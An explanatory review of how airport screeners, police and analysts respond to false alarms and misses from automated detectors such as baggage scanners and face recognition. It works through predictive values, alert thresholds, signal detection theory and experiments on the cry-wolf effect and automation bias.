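# How officers respond to false positives and false negatives from automated detection systems in homeland security and criminal justice

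## Detection errors and the officers who review alerts

Automated detection systems in homeland security and criminal justice check X-ray images, photographs, sounds, video or computer files and raise an alert when something in them resembles a threat or a person on record. A screener, border officer, police officer or analyst usually receives the alert and decides whether to open the bag, stop the traveller, drive to the address or do nothing. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert when there is no threat or match. A false negative, or miss, occurs when there is a threat or match but the system raises no alert or reports "no match". Both kinds of error can change how officers judge later results. A screener who has just opened nine harmless bags may judge the tenth alarm differently, and may examine the images less carefully after a morning without alarms.

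### The systems

Explosives detectors for baggage are X-ray machines with software that raises alarms automatically. Those for checked baggage mostly use computed tomography (CT), as hospital scanners do. A National Academies committee studied their false alarms for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens air travellers. The scanner builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, and software estimates the material properties of the items in it and raises an alarm when the estimates meet TSA's criteria for explosives. Because the machine checks only these properties and does not identify the explosive itself, a harmless item that meets the same criteria also sets off an alarm, and so can several items that the software has merged into one. At passenger checkpoints, detectors for cabin baggage can draw a red frame around the suspect area of the image.

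Face recognition software turns a face image into a string of numbers and computes how similar two strings are. A one-to-one check compares a traveller's face with a single photograph, such as the one in a passport, and returns a match or no match. A database search compares one image, often a still from a security camera, with thousands or millions of stored photographs and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. *Forensic Technology* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the typical length of such a list as 20 to 100 faces, though one state laboratory told GAO that it may get five. Searches with fingerprints from crime scenes work the same way.

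Gunshot detection uses microphones mounted on poles and rooftops. Software works out where a bang came from by comparing its arrival times at several microphones, and classifies it as gunfire or something else, such as a firework. In some systems, a human reviewer listens to the recording before the alert goes to the police.

Camera-based weapon detection uses video from ordinary security cameras in schools, stations and shops. The software searches each frame for the shape of a gun or a knife. A dark object in someone's hand can produce a false alarm, and a gun under a coat produces no alarm.

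Border sensors include radar, cameras on towers, and buried devices that detect footsteps or vehicles. Cattle, deer, and border agents can set them off.

Online platforms compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, or use software to classify new images, and the resulting tips go to police investigators. These systems can flag an innocent family photograph, and they may miss new abuse material that matches no stored fingerprint.

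### Where the officer stands

In alarm resolution, a person decides whether an alert is true. At some airports, a screener does this on screen, looking at the X-ray image with its red frame and either clearing the bag or sending it to a colleague, who tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, note that many airports allow 15 seconds for the decision. If the screener clears a bag that the machine had rightly flagged, nobody opens it. US checked baggage also goes through on-screen resolution, and TSA plans to regionalize the work, according to its *Checked Baggage Roadmap*.

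A screener who recognizes that the object framed by an alarm is harmless still has to search the rest of the image. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) pointed out that an attacker could pack an object that is sure to cause a false alarm to draw attention away from a smaller real threat in the same bag. This can also happen by accident through a miscue, which is an alarm that marks the wrong place in an image that has a real target elsewhere, such as a frame around a block of cheese in a bag that also holds a knife.

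Airports can instead send every bag that triggers an alarm straight to a second check, without letting the screener decide first. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that works with airports, most countries handle cabin baggage this way. This stops a tired or sceptical screener from dismissing a true alarm, but it requires more labour. CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of all bags to a second check, and cites simulations in which airports could handle about 5% without extra staff.

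Reviewing a candidate list differs from confirming or dismissing a single alarm. The analyst must choose among faces or prints that the software has already selected for their similarity, and must be free to conclude that none match. People GAO interviewed about fingerprint work warned that an analyst may come to rely on the list and feel obliged to find a match in it.

Some officers in the field act on alerts that others have passed on. A patrol officer who answers a gunshot alert has typically not heard the recording, and a detective given a name from a face search may never have seen the other candidates. Doubts about an alert can be lost before it reaches them. GAO describes this problem with fingerprint software, whose similarity scores do not express how strong the evidence for a match is. Investigators therefore get no measure of confidence from the algorithm and depend on the analyst's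 account.

A detector's own test results do not show how well it works with the people who act on its output, so testers have to measure the human-machine system as a whole. Suppose a machine flags 80% of bombs and screeners wrongly clear a quarter of those alarms. The combined hit rate is 60%, unless the screeners also find some of the bombs that the machine missed. In 1999 the National Research Council called for machine and operator to be certified together. It complained that the Federal Aviation Administration certified only the equipment, although the two together sometimes performed well below the machine alone.

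### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1,000 bags pass through a detector and 30 of them hold test items. The prevalence, or the share of screened cases that contain a real target, is 3%. The detector flags 80% of real targets (its hit rate) and 10% of harmless bags (its false alarm rate). It therefore flags 24 test items and misses 6. It flags 97 of the 970 harmless bags and passes the other 873.

The screener cannot see these rates. What the screener sees is 121 alarms, of which 24 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 24/121, or about 20%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "clear" results that are correct, here 873/879, or about 99.3%. With *p* for prevalence, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the general formulas are:

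PPV = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

NPV = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*)]

Both predictive values depend on prevalence as well as on the detector. If there is one real threat among a million bags and the detector is unchanged, it flags about 100,000 harmless bags and has an 80% chance of flagging the threat. About one alarm in 125,000 is correct. The NPV rises to 99.99998% even though the detector still misses one threat in five, because threats are so rare that a bag picked at random has a 99.9999% chance of being harmless.

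Bombs are probably rarer than one in a million bags. An older National Academies report assumed only a few devices a year in over a billion pieces of baggage. Guns are more common. TSA (2025) counted 6,678 firearms stopped at US airports in 2024, not including any that went undetected, against more than 2 billion carry-on items, or roughly one for every 300,000.

Screeners nevertheless see targets fairly often, because airports use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of prohibited items into real X-ray images during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes for TIP: raising the prevalence of targets, giving screeners feedback that real threats hardly ever provide, and measuring screeners' performance. CASRA estimates that TIP raises the prevalence of prohibited items to about 2 to 4%, and that explosives, real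 or simulated, appear in 1 to 2% of images once covert tests are included. The 1,000-bag example therefore resembles what screeners see at work, while the million-bag example is closer to the risk that screening is meant to address.

### Published error rates for baggage detectors

The best available figures are for cabin-baggage machines that X-ray the bag from several angles and meet Standard C2, a European performance standard. Huegli and colleagues (2025) give hit rates of 75 to 90% and false alarm rates of 6 to 20%. In its 2021 newsletter, CASRA gave the typical C2 machine a hit rate of 80 to 90% and a false alarm rate of about 20%, and reported that some multi-view machines with updated software had reached hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%. These estimates are not independent, because Huegli also wrote the newsletter article, and the 2025 paper takes its range from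 a study published in 2018. The standard remains in use, and the European Civil Aviation Conference's list of tested equipment, updated in July, still includes C2 machines (ECAC, 2026).

The false alarm rates given for CT scanners at checkpoints are less certain. CASRA reported rates "possibly below 5%", based on information from airports and manufacturers, and in 2025 Huegli and colleagues still wrote that such machines could soon reach that level. Neither publication reports a measurement. CT does not guarantee a low false alarm rate, since the checked-baggage machines that worried the National Academies committee were also CT scanners.

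That committee also found reasons to doubt that certification results predict how the scanners perform in airports. TSA knew that false alarm rates could be substantially higher in the field than in the laboratory, but the committee could obtain only estimates of the overall rate. Part of the confusion was that the overall rate includes bags sent to manual inspection because the X-rays cannot penetrate an object or the bag was poorly positioned in the scanner, even though the software did not mistake anything in them for a bomb.

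### The alert threshold

Most detectors compute a score, such as an estimated density or the similarity of two faces, and raise an alert when the score exceeds a set value, called the alert threshold. The scores of harmless and dangerous bags overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates two things that a hit rate combines. Sensitivity, *d'*, measures how well an observer, whether a machine or a person, tells targets from non-targets. The response criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target". If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, then *d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Moving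 the threshold changes *c* but not *d'*, which only a better sensor or better software can raise.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, designed four alarm systems with the same *d'* of 2.32 for an experiment. Their rates show what the threshold does when applied to 10,000 bags with 300 test items among them:

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Items found | Items missed | False alarms | PPV |
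|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 273 | 27 | 1,455 | 16% |
| 85% | 10% | 255 | 45 | 970 | 21% |
| 75% | 5% | 225 | 75 | 485 | 32% |
| 67% | 3% | 201 | 99 | 291 | 41% |

From the top row to the bottom row, false alarms fall by 1,164, but the detector misses 72 more test items. Buyers of baggage detectors usually prefer the upper rows because a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm leads to a search, and because regulators set minimum standards for detection. The National Academies committee reports that TSA gave detection high priority and accepted many false alarms as a consequence.

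TSA told the committee that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time. One percentage point of the 494 million bags checked in 2024 is nearly 5 million bags. False alarms may also reduce safety, because people who resolve them are not looking for other threats, and the committee cited research suggesting that screeners come to expect a harmless cause behind every alarm. These are reasons to consider settings that produce fewer false alarms, even though they also detect fewer threats. CASRA compared a simulated detector with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate to one with rates of 86% and 20%, two settings with nearly equal sensitivity. It argued that a 60% hit rate might deter attackers because they avoid even moderate risks of being caught, but an experiment with screeners cannot test how attackers would respond.

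The balance of harms is different in face recognition because a false positive can lead to an innocent person's arrest. In a database search, the length of the candidate list acts much like a threshold. GAO reports that the FBI's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.88% of searches and left that person out of the top 50 in 0.28%. Going from one candidate to 50 therefore removes about two thirds of the misses but adds 49 wrong faces to nearly every list. Those rates apply when the person is in the database; otherwise, every face on the list is wrong.

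A photograph with a high similarity score can still be of the wrong person. CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a think-tank report partly funded by the Department of Homeland Security, warns that people read too much into these scores because of the "prosecutor's fallacy". They confuse the small chance that a stranger would score so high with the chance that someone who scores so high is a stranger. If one stranger's photograph in a million reaches a given score, about 45 strangers' photographs will reach it in a database of 45 million, roughly the size of the FBI's. The same threshold also produces different false alarm rates for different groups. GAO cites an algorithm that wrongly matched white women about three times as often as white men, though both rates were below 0.01%.

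### How officers respond

Compliance is how often an operator acts as if a target is present when the system raises an alert. Reliance is how often the operator acts as if no target is present when the system raises no alert. Higher compliance or reliance is not always better. In the 1,000-bag example, full compliance means searching 121 bags to find 24 target items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the burden of each search and the harm a missed item could do. Full reliance means that the six items the system missed go through.

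Automation bias is one of three errors that need separate names. It means giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. A detective shows it by arresting the man whose face ranks first on a candidate list, even though he is a head shorter than the robber on the video. A screener shows it by barely glancing at an image because the machine raised no alarm.

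The cry-wolf effect is when people ignore alerts, or respond to them slowly, after many false ones. An example is a screener who finds shampoo behind thirty alerts in a row and then clears the next one without checking it properly.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to each alert when people receive more alerts than they can handle. An investigator with 400 tips in the queue and time to read 100 properly will skim, even if most of the tips are sound. More accurate detection would help an airport screener whose alarms are often set off by shampoo, but the investigator needs fewer tips or more colleagues.

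## What decision theory predicts about responses to alerts

An alert raises the chance that a bag holds a threat or that a face belongs to a wanted person. Decision theory shows how much the chance rises, whether the officer should act, and how to weigh the alert against what the officer can see. It describes an ideal officer, and real officers differ, but without that ideal it is hard to judge whether a screener who dismissed an alarm was careless or sensible.

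### How an alert changes the odds

The odds of a target are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. In the 1,000-bag example, the odds before screening are 30 to 970, or about 1 to 32. With *H* again for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the odds after each result:

odds after an alert = prior odds × *H* / *F*

odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − *H*) / (1 − *F*)

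In the example, *H* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so an alert multiplies the odds that the bag holds a test item by 8, to 24 to 97. This is equivalent to the PPV of about 20%. If there is no alert, the odds are multiplied by 0.22, which leaves a 0.7% chance that the bag holds one.

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds of a target by 8 whether targets are common or rare, so in the million-bag example the odds after an alert are still only 1 to 125,000.

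### When to act on an alert

Let *C*_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive and *C*_miss the cost of ignoring a true alert. An officer who acts on every alert pays *C*_FP whenever the alert is false, an average of (1 − PPV) × *C*_FP per alert. An officer who ignores every alert pays an average of PPV × *C*_miss. Acting is cheaper when

PPV > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_miss)

How probable a threat must be before an officer should act on an alert depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false positive and the cost of a false negative. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this form of the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Doctors have their own version, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment.

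If missing an item is 99 times as bad as a needless search, a bag is worth searching when the probability that it holds one is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The screener should then search every bag that triggers an alarm, since 20% of them hold test items, and can let the others through, since only 0.7% of them do. If one bag in a million holds a bomb, searching after every alarm is worthwhile only if missing a bomb is more than 125,000 times as bad as a needless search. At $10 a search, that is $1.25 million, far less than the loss of an airliner and its passengers.

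An arrest has a much higher threshold because a false positive is itself a serious harm. If arresting an innocent person is four times as bad as failing to arrest a guilty one, police should arrest only when the probability of guilt is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the same ratio as its example. A face match alone rarely makes guilt that likely. If the robber and 45 strangers in a database all reach the same similarity score, and nothing else distinguishes them, each has about a 2% chance of being the robber.

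A 2% chance may still justify a smaller step, such as checking whether the man was in town that day. The odds that he is guilty are 1 to 45. To raise them to 4 to 1, the detective needs further evidence that is 180 times as likely if the man is guilty as if he is innocent. That evidence must also be independent of the match. If an eyewitness picks the same man from a set of photographs, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the robber.

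The rule also lets us infer people's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a police force that sends a car only when at least one alert in five is genuine treats ignoring a genuine alert as four times as bad as responding to a false one, even if it has never stated this.

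### When ignoring alerts is an error

Ignoring alerts is reasonable when their PPV is below the threshold for the action in question. Suppose cattle cause 199 of every 200 alerts from a border sensor, and a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a wasted drive. The threshold is about 2% and the PPV is 0.5%, so agents are right to stay put, and the agency needs a better sensor or a check that takes less effort than a drive, such as a camera.

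A large share of false alarms does not by itself justify ignoring alerts. At the 1% threshold, a screener should search even if 98 alarms in 100 are false. A run of false alarms is also weak evidence that the next one is false. If one alarm in five is correct, nine in a row will be false about 13% of the time, and the tenth still has a 20% chance of being correct. The screener has better reason to doubt an alarm when the image shows a bottle of shampoo inside the red frame, because that is evidence about this particular bag.

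Officers may also apply the rule correctly but weigh only the consequences they face themselves. A screener has to do the search and deal with the passenger's annoyance, while a missed threat endangers the people on the aircraft. Dismissing an alarm can therefore be sensible for the screener and bad for everyone else, in which case more training in probability will not help much.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that the rule needs accurate probabilities and leaves no option to abstain. Officers often lack such probabilities, but they can usually abstain. For example, a screener who is unsure can send the bag to a colleague for trace testing.

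### Combining the alert with the officer's own view

So far the officer has known nothing except the alert. A screener also sees the image, and signal detection theory treats the screener as a second detector with a sensitivity, *d'*, and a response criterion. One way to express the criterion is *β*, the number of times likelier the image must be with a target than without one before the screener says "target". Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best value. When correct decisions cost nothing, it is

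*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × *C*_FP / *C*_miss

where *p* is the chance of a target before the screener looks. Without a detector, *p* is the prevalence. After an alert, *p* is the PPV, and after silence it is 1 − NPV. The ideal screener therefore uses two criteria, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one after silence. Dividing the natural logarithm of *β* by the screener's *d'* gives the criterion *c*.

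Suppose the screener has a *d'* of 2 and a miss is again 99 times as costly as a search. Across the 1,000 bags, the best possible results are:

| Situation | *β* | *c* | Test items found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.33 | −0.56 | 28 of 30 | 320 of 970 |
| After an alert | 0.04 | −1.60 | 24 of 24 | 70 of 97 |
| After silence | 1.47 | 0.19 | 5 of 6 | 102 of 873 |

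With the detector, the ideal screener finds 29 items instead of 28 and searches 172 harmless bags instead of 320. The screener dismisses an alarm only when the image is at least 24 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from a dangerous one, a condition that 27 false alarms meet. The screener also searches 107 bags that the machine passed and finds five of the six items the machine missed.

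According to Meyer and Kuchar, the best ratio between the two criteria depends only on the detector. In this example, *β* should be 36 times as high after silence as after an alert, whatever a search costs and however well the screener can spot threats. Researchers can therefore test whether people give a detector the right weight without knowing how much they fear a miss. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

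### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance with a warning system's alerts and reliance on its silence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, summarizes the resulting prediction that compliance should depend only on the PPV, because the PPV is the probability that an alert is correct, and reliance should depend only on the NPV, the probability that silence is correct.

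They measure both as shifts from the criterion that the same person uses without a detector. Compliance is the unaided *c* minus the *c* after an alert, and reliance is the *c* after silence minus the unaided *c*. A value of zero means that the person takes no notice of the detector. For a screener with a *d'* of 2, the ideal values are:

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ideal compliance | Ideal reliance |
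|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Doubling the false alarm rate reduces ideal compliance by a third and ideal reliance by only 8%. Doubling the share of targets that the detector misses, from 20% to 40%, reduces ideal reliance by almost half and ideal compliance by 14%. The usual summary of Meyer's model is that false positives reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, but each kind of error also has a smaller effect on the other response because it changes both predictive values. A small loss of reliance after extra false alarms is therefore consistent with the model.

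Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, claim instead that false alarms heavily damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance. They took slower responses to alerts as a sign of lost compliance. They took worse performance on a second task as a sign of lost reliance, reasoning that people who don't trust the machine to alert them keep checking its data and neglect their other work.

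To explain why false alarms make people distrust silence, Dixon and colleagues suggest that alarms pull attention to the monitored display, and that operators may look ahead at the data to prepare for the next alarm. They also suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as faulty. Wiczorek and colleagues doubted that noticeability was the whole explanation, because low PPV reduced reliance in their experiment even though participants learned of every false alarm and miss. They propose that people fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence as soon as they lose any trust in the system.

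At an airport, false alarms are much easier to notice than misses. A screener learns of a false alarm when a colleague opens the bag, but nobody opens a bag that both the machine and the screener have passed. Misses can reduce officers' reliance on a detector only if officers find out about them, so without outside tests and published failures, officers may keep trusting even a poor detector when it doesn't raise an alarm.

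### Two accounts of automation bias

Automation bias may arise because officers look at less of the evidence, or because they look as carefully as ever but shift their criterion too far, so that they agree with the machine on weak evidence. The ideal screener also shifts its criterion in response to alerts, so only the excess shift counts as bias.

The accounts lead to different remedies. If officers have stopped examining the evidence, requiring them to examine it before they see the alert should help. If they examine it but give the alert too much weight, they need accurate information about how often alerts are right.

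Researchers can try to tell whether people have shifted their criterion or are looking less by calculating *d'* separately for trials with and without an alert, and comparing both with unaided performance. A pure shift in criterion leaves *d'* unchanged, whereas looking less lowers it. But *d'* also falls if people look carefully and then occasionally follow the machine's output anyway. Eye tracking, viewing times and records of which files an investigator opened are more direct evidence of looking.

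The size of the contradiction matters too. An officer with a shifted criterion should still reject a match when the suspect is a head shorter than the robber, and should make most of their mistakes in doubtful cases. But an officer who has not checked the match will miss even obvious contradictions.

Another test compares people who judge the case before seeing the machine's verdict with people who see both together. If the bias disappears when people judge first, it more likely comes from people looking less, although people who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI advice, of which 20 used a sequence of steps and only four showed the advice and task together (some did both). In much of that literature, therefore, people have already looked at the case before they see the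 advice, whereas a screener sees the image with the frame already on it.

A shift towards the machine's verdict does not prove that people are adjusting their decision criterion. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that any strategy of tending to agree with the machine will produce such a shift, including tossing a coin whenever the person and the machine disagree.

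### Benchmarks for joint decisions

Bartlett and McCarley therefore calculated how well a person and a machine would perform together under several fixed strategies. The figures here come from applying their formulas to a person with a *d'* of 2 and a machine with a *d'* of 3. This machine is right 93% of the time when half the cases contain targets and both errors are equally costly.

| Strategy | How the two opinions combine | Joint *d'* |
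|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the two evidence scores, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge | 3.61 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the two scores equally | 3.54 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Move the person's criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.27 |
| Either one | Say "target" if the person or the machine does | 3.09 |
| Best decides | Always follow the more sensitive judge | 3.00 |
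| Probability matching | Follow the machine on a random 93% of cases, and the person otherwise | 2.91 |
| Coin flip | Choose at random when the two disagree | 2.42 |

The two weighting strategies need the machine's score, so a screener who sees only an alarm or no alarm cannot use them. Optimal weighting gives a joint *d'* equal to the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. Requiring both the screener and the machine to detect a target gives the same *d'* as accepting a detection from either one, but with fewer false alarms and more misses.

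*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* describes probability matching as choosing an answer 70% of the time when one believes it is 70% likely to be right, although choosing it every time would be right more often. Bartlett and McCarley's participants sorted images of coloured dots with a sensitivity close to the probability matching benchmark.

Under a coin-flip strategy, the pair is right about 89% of the time, compared with 93% for the machine alone. Adding a person to a good detector can therefore make detection worse. Meyer and Kuchar show that trusting a poor detector too much can make the pair perform worse than the person would alone. They find the largest gains when the person and machine are about equally sensitive. Two judges who each have a *d'* of 1 can reach 1.3 together, but a person with a *d'* of 1 raises a machine's from 2 to only about 2.06.

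Even these estimated gains are probably too high, because the calculations assume that person and machine err independently. A screener and a detector that examine the same X-ray image may both mistake a block of cheese for explosives. The problem is worse in face recognition, because the software selects strangers whom a person is likely to confuse with the suspect.

### Testable predictions

- When false alarms become more common and nothing else changes, officers will answer alerts more slowly or dismiss more of them, including some true ones.
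- If a miss becomes more costly, an ideal officer will search more bags both after alerts and after silence. The ratio between the two values of *β* will stay the same.
- On Meyer's model, extra false alarms will have little effect on how closely officers check cases without an alert. Dixon and colleagues predict that checking will increase markedly and that other work will suffer.
- Extra misses will reduce reliance, but only among officers who learn of them.
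- If automation bias comes from less looking, officers will spend less time on the evidence and overlook obvious contradictions, and judging before the alert will remove most of the effect. If it comes from a shifted criterion, viewing time will stay the same and the errors will cluster in doubtful cases.
- Officers who weigh alerts well will outperform both the detector alone and their own unaided judgment. Officers who settle disagreements at random will do worse than a detector that is much more sensitive than they are.

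## Experiments on false alarms with students and airport screeners

Psychologists test the cry-wolf effect by giving volunteers, mostly students, an alarm system, setting the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), and counting how many alarms the volunteers answer. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two early experiments published in 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people answered quickly when the PPV was 39% or more and slowly when it was 25%. Bliss and colleagues tried PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%. Most of their participants used probability matching, answering roughly the share of alarms they expected to be correct. About 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

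### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 students, who played the operator of a chemical plant. A container of product arrived about every ten seconds, and an alarm system showed a green light if it classified the product as good and a red light if it classified it as faulty. The student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. In every group, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to about 82%, which gave five groups with positive predictive values (PPVs, the share of alarms that are correct) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The students did mental arithmetic at the same time and earned money for points in both tasks.

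In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system was right. By the end, students answered nearly all alarms when the PPV was 70% or 90%, and about 16% of alarms when it was 10%. But students in the same group behaved very differently from one another. Of the 35 whose system had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all.

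Most of the students who ignored the alarms were making the best choice. A needless rework and a missed fault each lost two points, so answering an alarm was worthwhile only if the PPV was above 50%. The students who answered some alarms did worse. The 30% group answered 47% of the alarms. Since they could not tell true alarms from false ones, this would make them right about 51% of the time, whereas ignoring every alarm would have made them right 70% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to the PPV, but weak evidence that false alarms lead them into error. Ignoring alarms in this way would be a serious error at an airport, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

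### Checking and workload

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always revealed the right answer. Each check interrupted their arithmetic for about eight seconds. Hardly anyone now ignored alarms. Of the 32 students with a PPV of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. The others kept checking, although most checks showed that the alarm was false.

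Students made the right decision after 98% of alarms when the positive predictive value (PPV) was 10%, but after only 82% when it was 70%, because they followed many of the more reliable alarms without checking. Checking also left less time for the arithmetic task. Students in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 problems each, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The students also treated the two kinds of error differently, although the points were the same for both. When the PPV was 90%, most accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when it was 10%, they would not accept the same risk of passing a faulty one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following an alarm than for wrongly ignoring one.

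The third experiment, with 60 students, made each check take about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The fourth experiment returned to the quick check but gave another 60 students a third task, opening and closing valves in a set order. This brought back the cry-wolf effect when the PPV was 10%. Students in that group ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When the PPV was 30%, students still checked most alarms.

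Having too much other work therefore seems to matter more than how long a check takes, though groups of 12 are small. Airport screeners can judge alarms better than the students in the first experiment could, because the X-ray image provides some evidence about each alarm. But the image is a much poorer check than the one in the later experiments, because explosives can look harmless on an X-ray.

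### False alarms and misses as causes of disuse

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley claimed that false alarms do wider damage than misses, based on a 2007 experiment with 32 students. Rice and McCarley reported the same difference in 2011, using simulated baggage screening. If this is generally true, designers who lower the alert threshold to avoid misses may encourage operators to ignore the whole system.

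Later experiments give this claim only partial support. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018), participants searched simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. A points scheme encouraged some to report targets freely, some to be cautious and some to be neutral. Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the one prone to false alarms. But false alarms did not generally harm speed or accuracy more than misses did. McCarley co-wrote both earlier papers, so he had no obvious reason to want a different result.

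Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, favoured warning systems that make more false alarms and fewer misses. Their student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a display warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In the first of two experiments, the warning system made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft; in the second, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second system, but they kept the cursor on target better and judged conflicts more accurately.

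The predictive values help explain this result. Changing the threshold lowered the PPV only from 78% to 72%, while it raised the NPV from 71% to 82%. The pilots could trust alerts almost as much as before and the absence of an alert considerably more, so they could spend more time on steering. Two systems with the same total number of errors can differ greatly in how much an operator should trust each of their outputs, so it is hard to say in general whether false alarms or misses are worse.

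Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, students almost always accepted the green light in all three groups where the NPV was at least 86%, although the PPV in those groups ranged from 10% to 50%. But the design could have hidden an effect, because the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, which may have offset any effect of the false alarms on reliance.

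Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, looked at whether the asymmetry comes from fear of misses. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid suggested an answer, and the students could respond at once or give up two points for a second look. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. Wiczorek and Meyer told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

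One aid gave many false alarms, with a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%. Students who believed they were looking for cancer often took a second look with this aid, after both alerts and silence, while those who thought they were sorting tissue did so much less. The cover story made little difference with the other two aids. Even when the PPV and NPV were both 80%, students took a second look more often after silence than after an alert, which suggests they feared misses more than false alarms.

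This may not apply to security screening, because the system's silence was wrong one time in five in the experiment. In the 1,000-bag example it is wrong less than one time in 100, so a screener has much less reason to doubt it. The more consistent finding across these experiments is that false alarms make people slower or less willing to act on alerts, while evidence that they also make people distrust silence is mixed.

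### Plausible and implausible false alarms

In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether it matters how obvious an automated aid's false alarms are. They had 120 psychology students search 256 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The aid either framed an object or reported that there was no target. For half of the students, its false alarms fell on objects that resembled weapons, and for the other half on objects that did not, which made the mistakes more obvious. The researchers also varied the aid's accuracy (91% or 72%) and gave half of the students a written explanation of why it might fail.

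One might expect silly mistakes to do more damage, because they make the aid look stupid. In fact, students who saw implausible false alarms performed better, with a *d'* of 2.57 compared with 2.14 for those who saw plausible ones. This gap of 0.43 was larger than the gap of 0.25 between students with the more accurate aid and those with the less accurate one. Students accepted 79% of alarms when the false ones were plausible and 70% when they were not. Here the lower compliance was a good sign, because the students were rejecting alarms that were wrong. (In their abstract, Chavaillaz and colleagues state both effects the other way round, but the averages in their results are clear.)

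A better detector could therefore make some of a screener's decisions harder. If improved software stops flagging socks and plastic boxes, the remaining false alarms will be those that people also find difficult. There will also be fewer false alarms, but the experiment did not test the effect of that because it kept their number the same in both groups.

The explanation told students that the software could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. It did not improve their *d'*, and they took longer to report a weapon, 1.59 seconds instead of 1.37. With the less accurate aid, they also took about a second longer to clear a harmless bag. The explanation was only a short text on a screen, and training with examples and feedback might work better.

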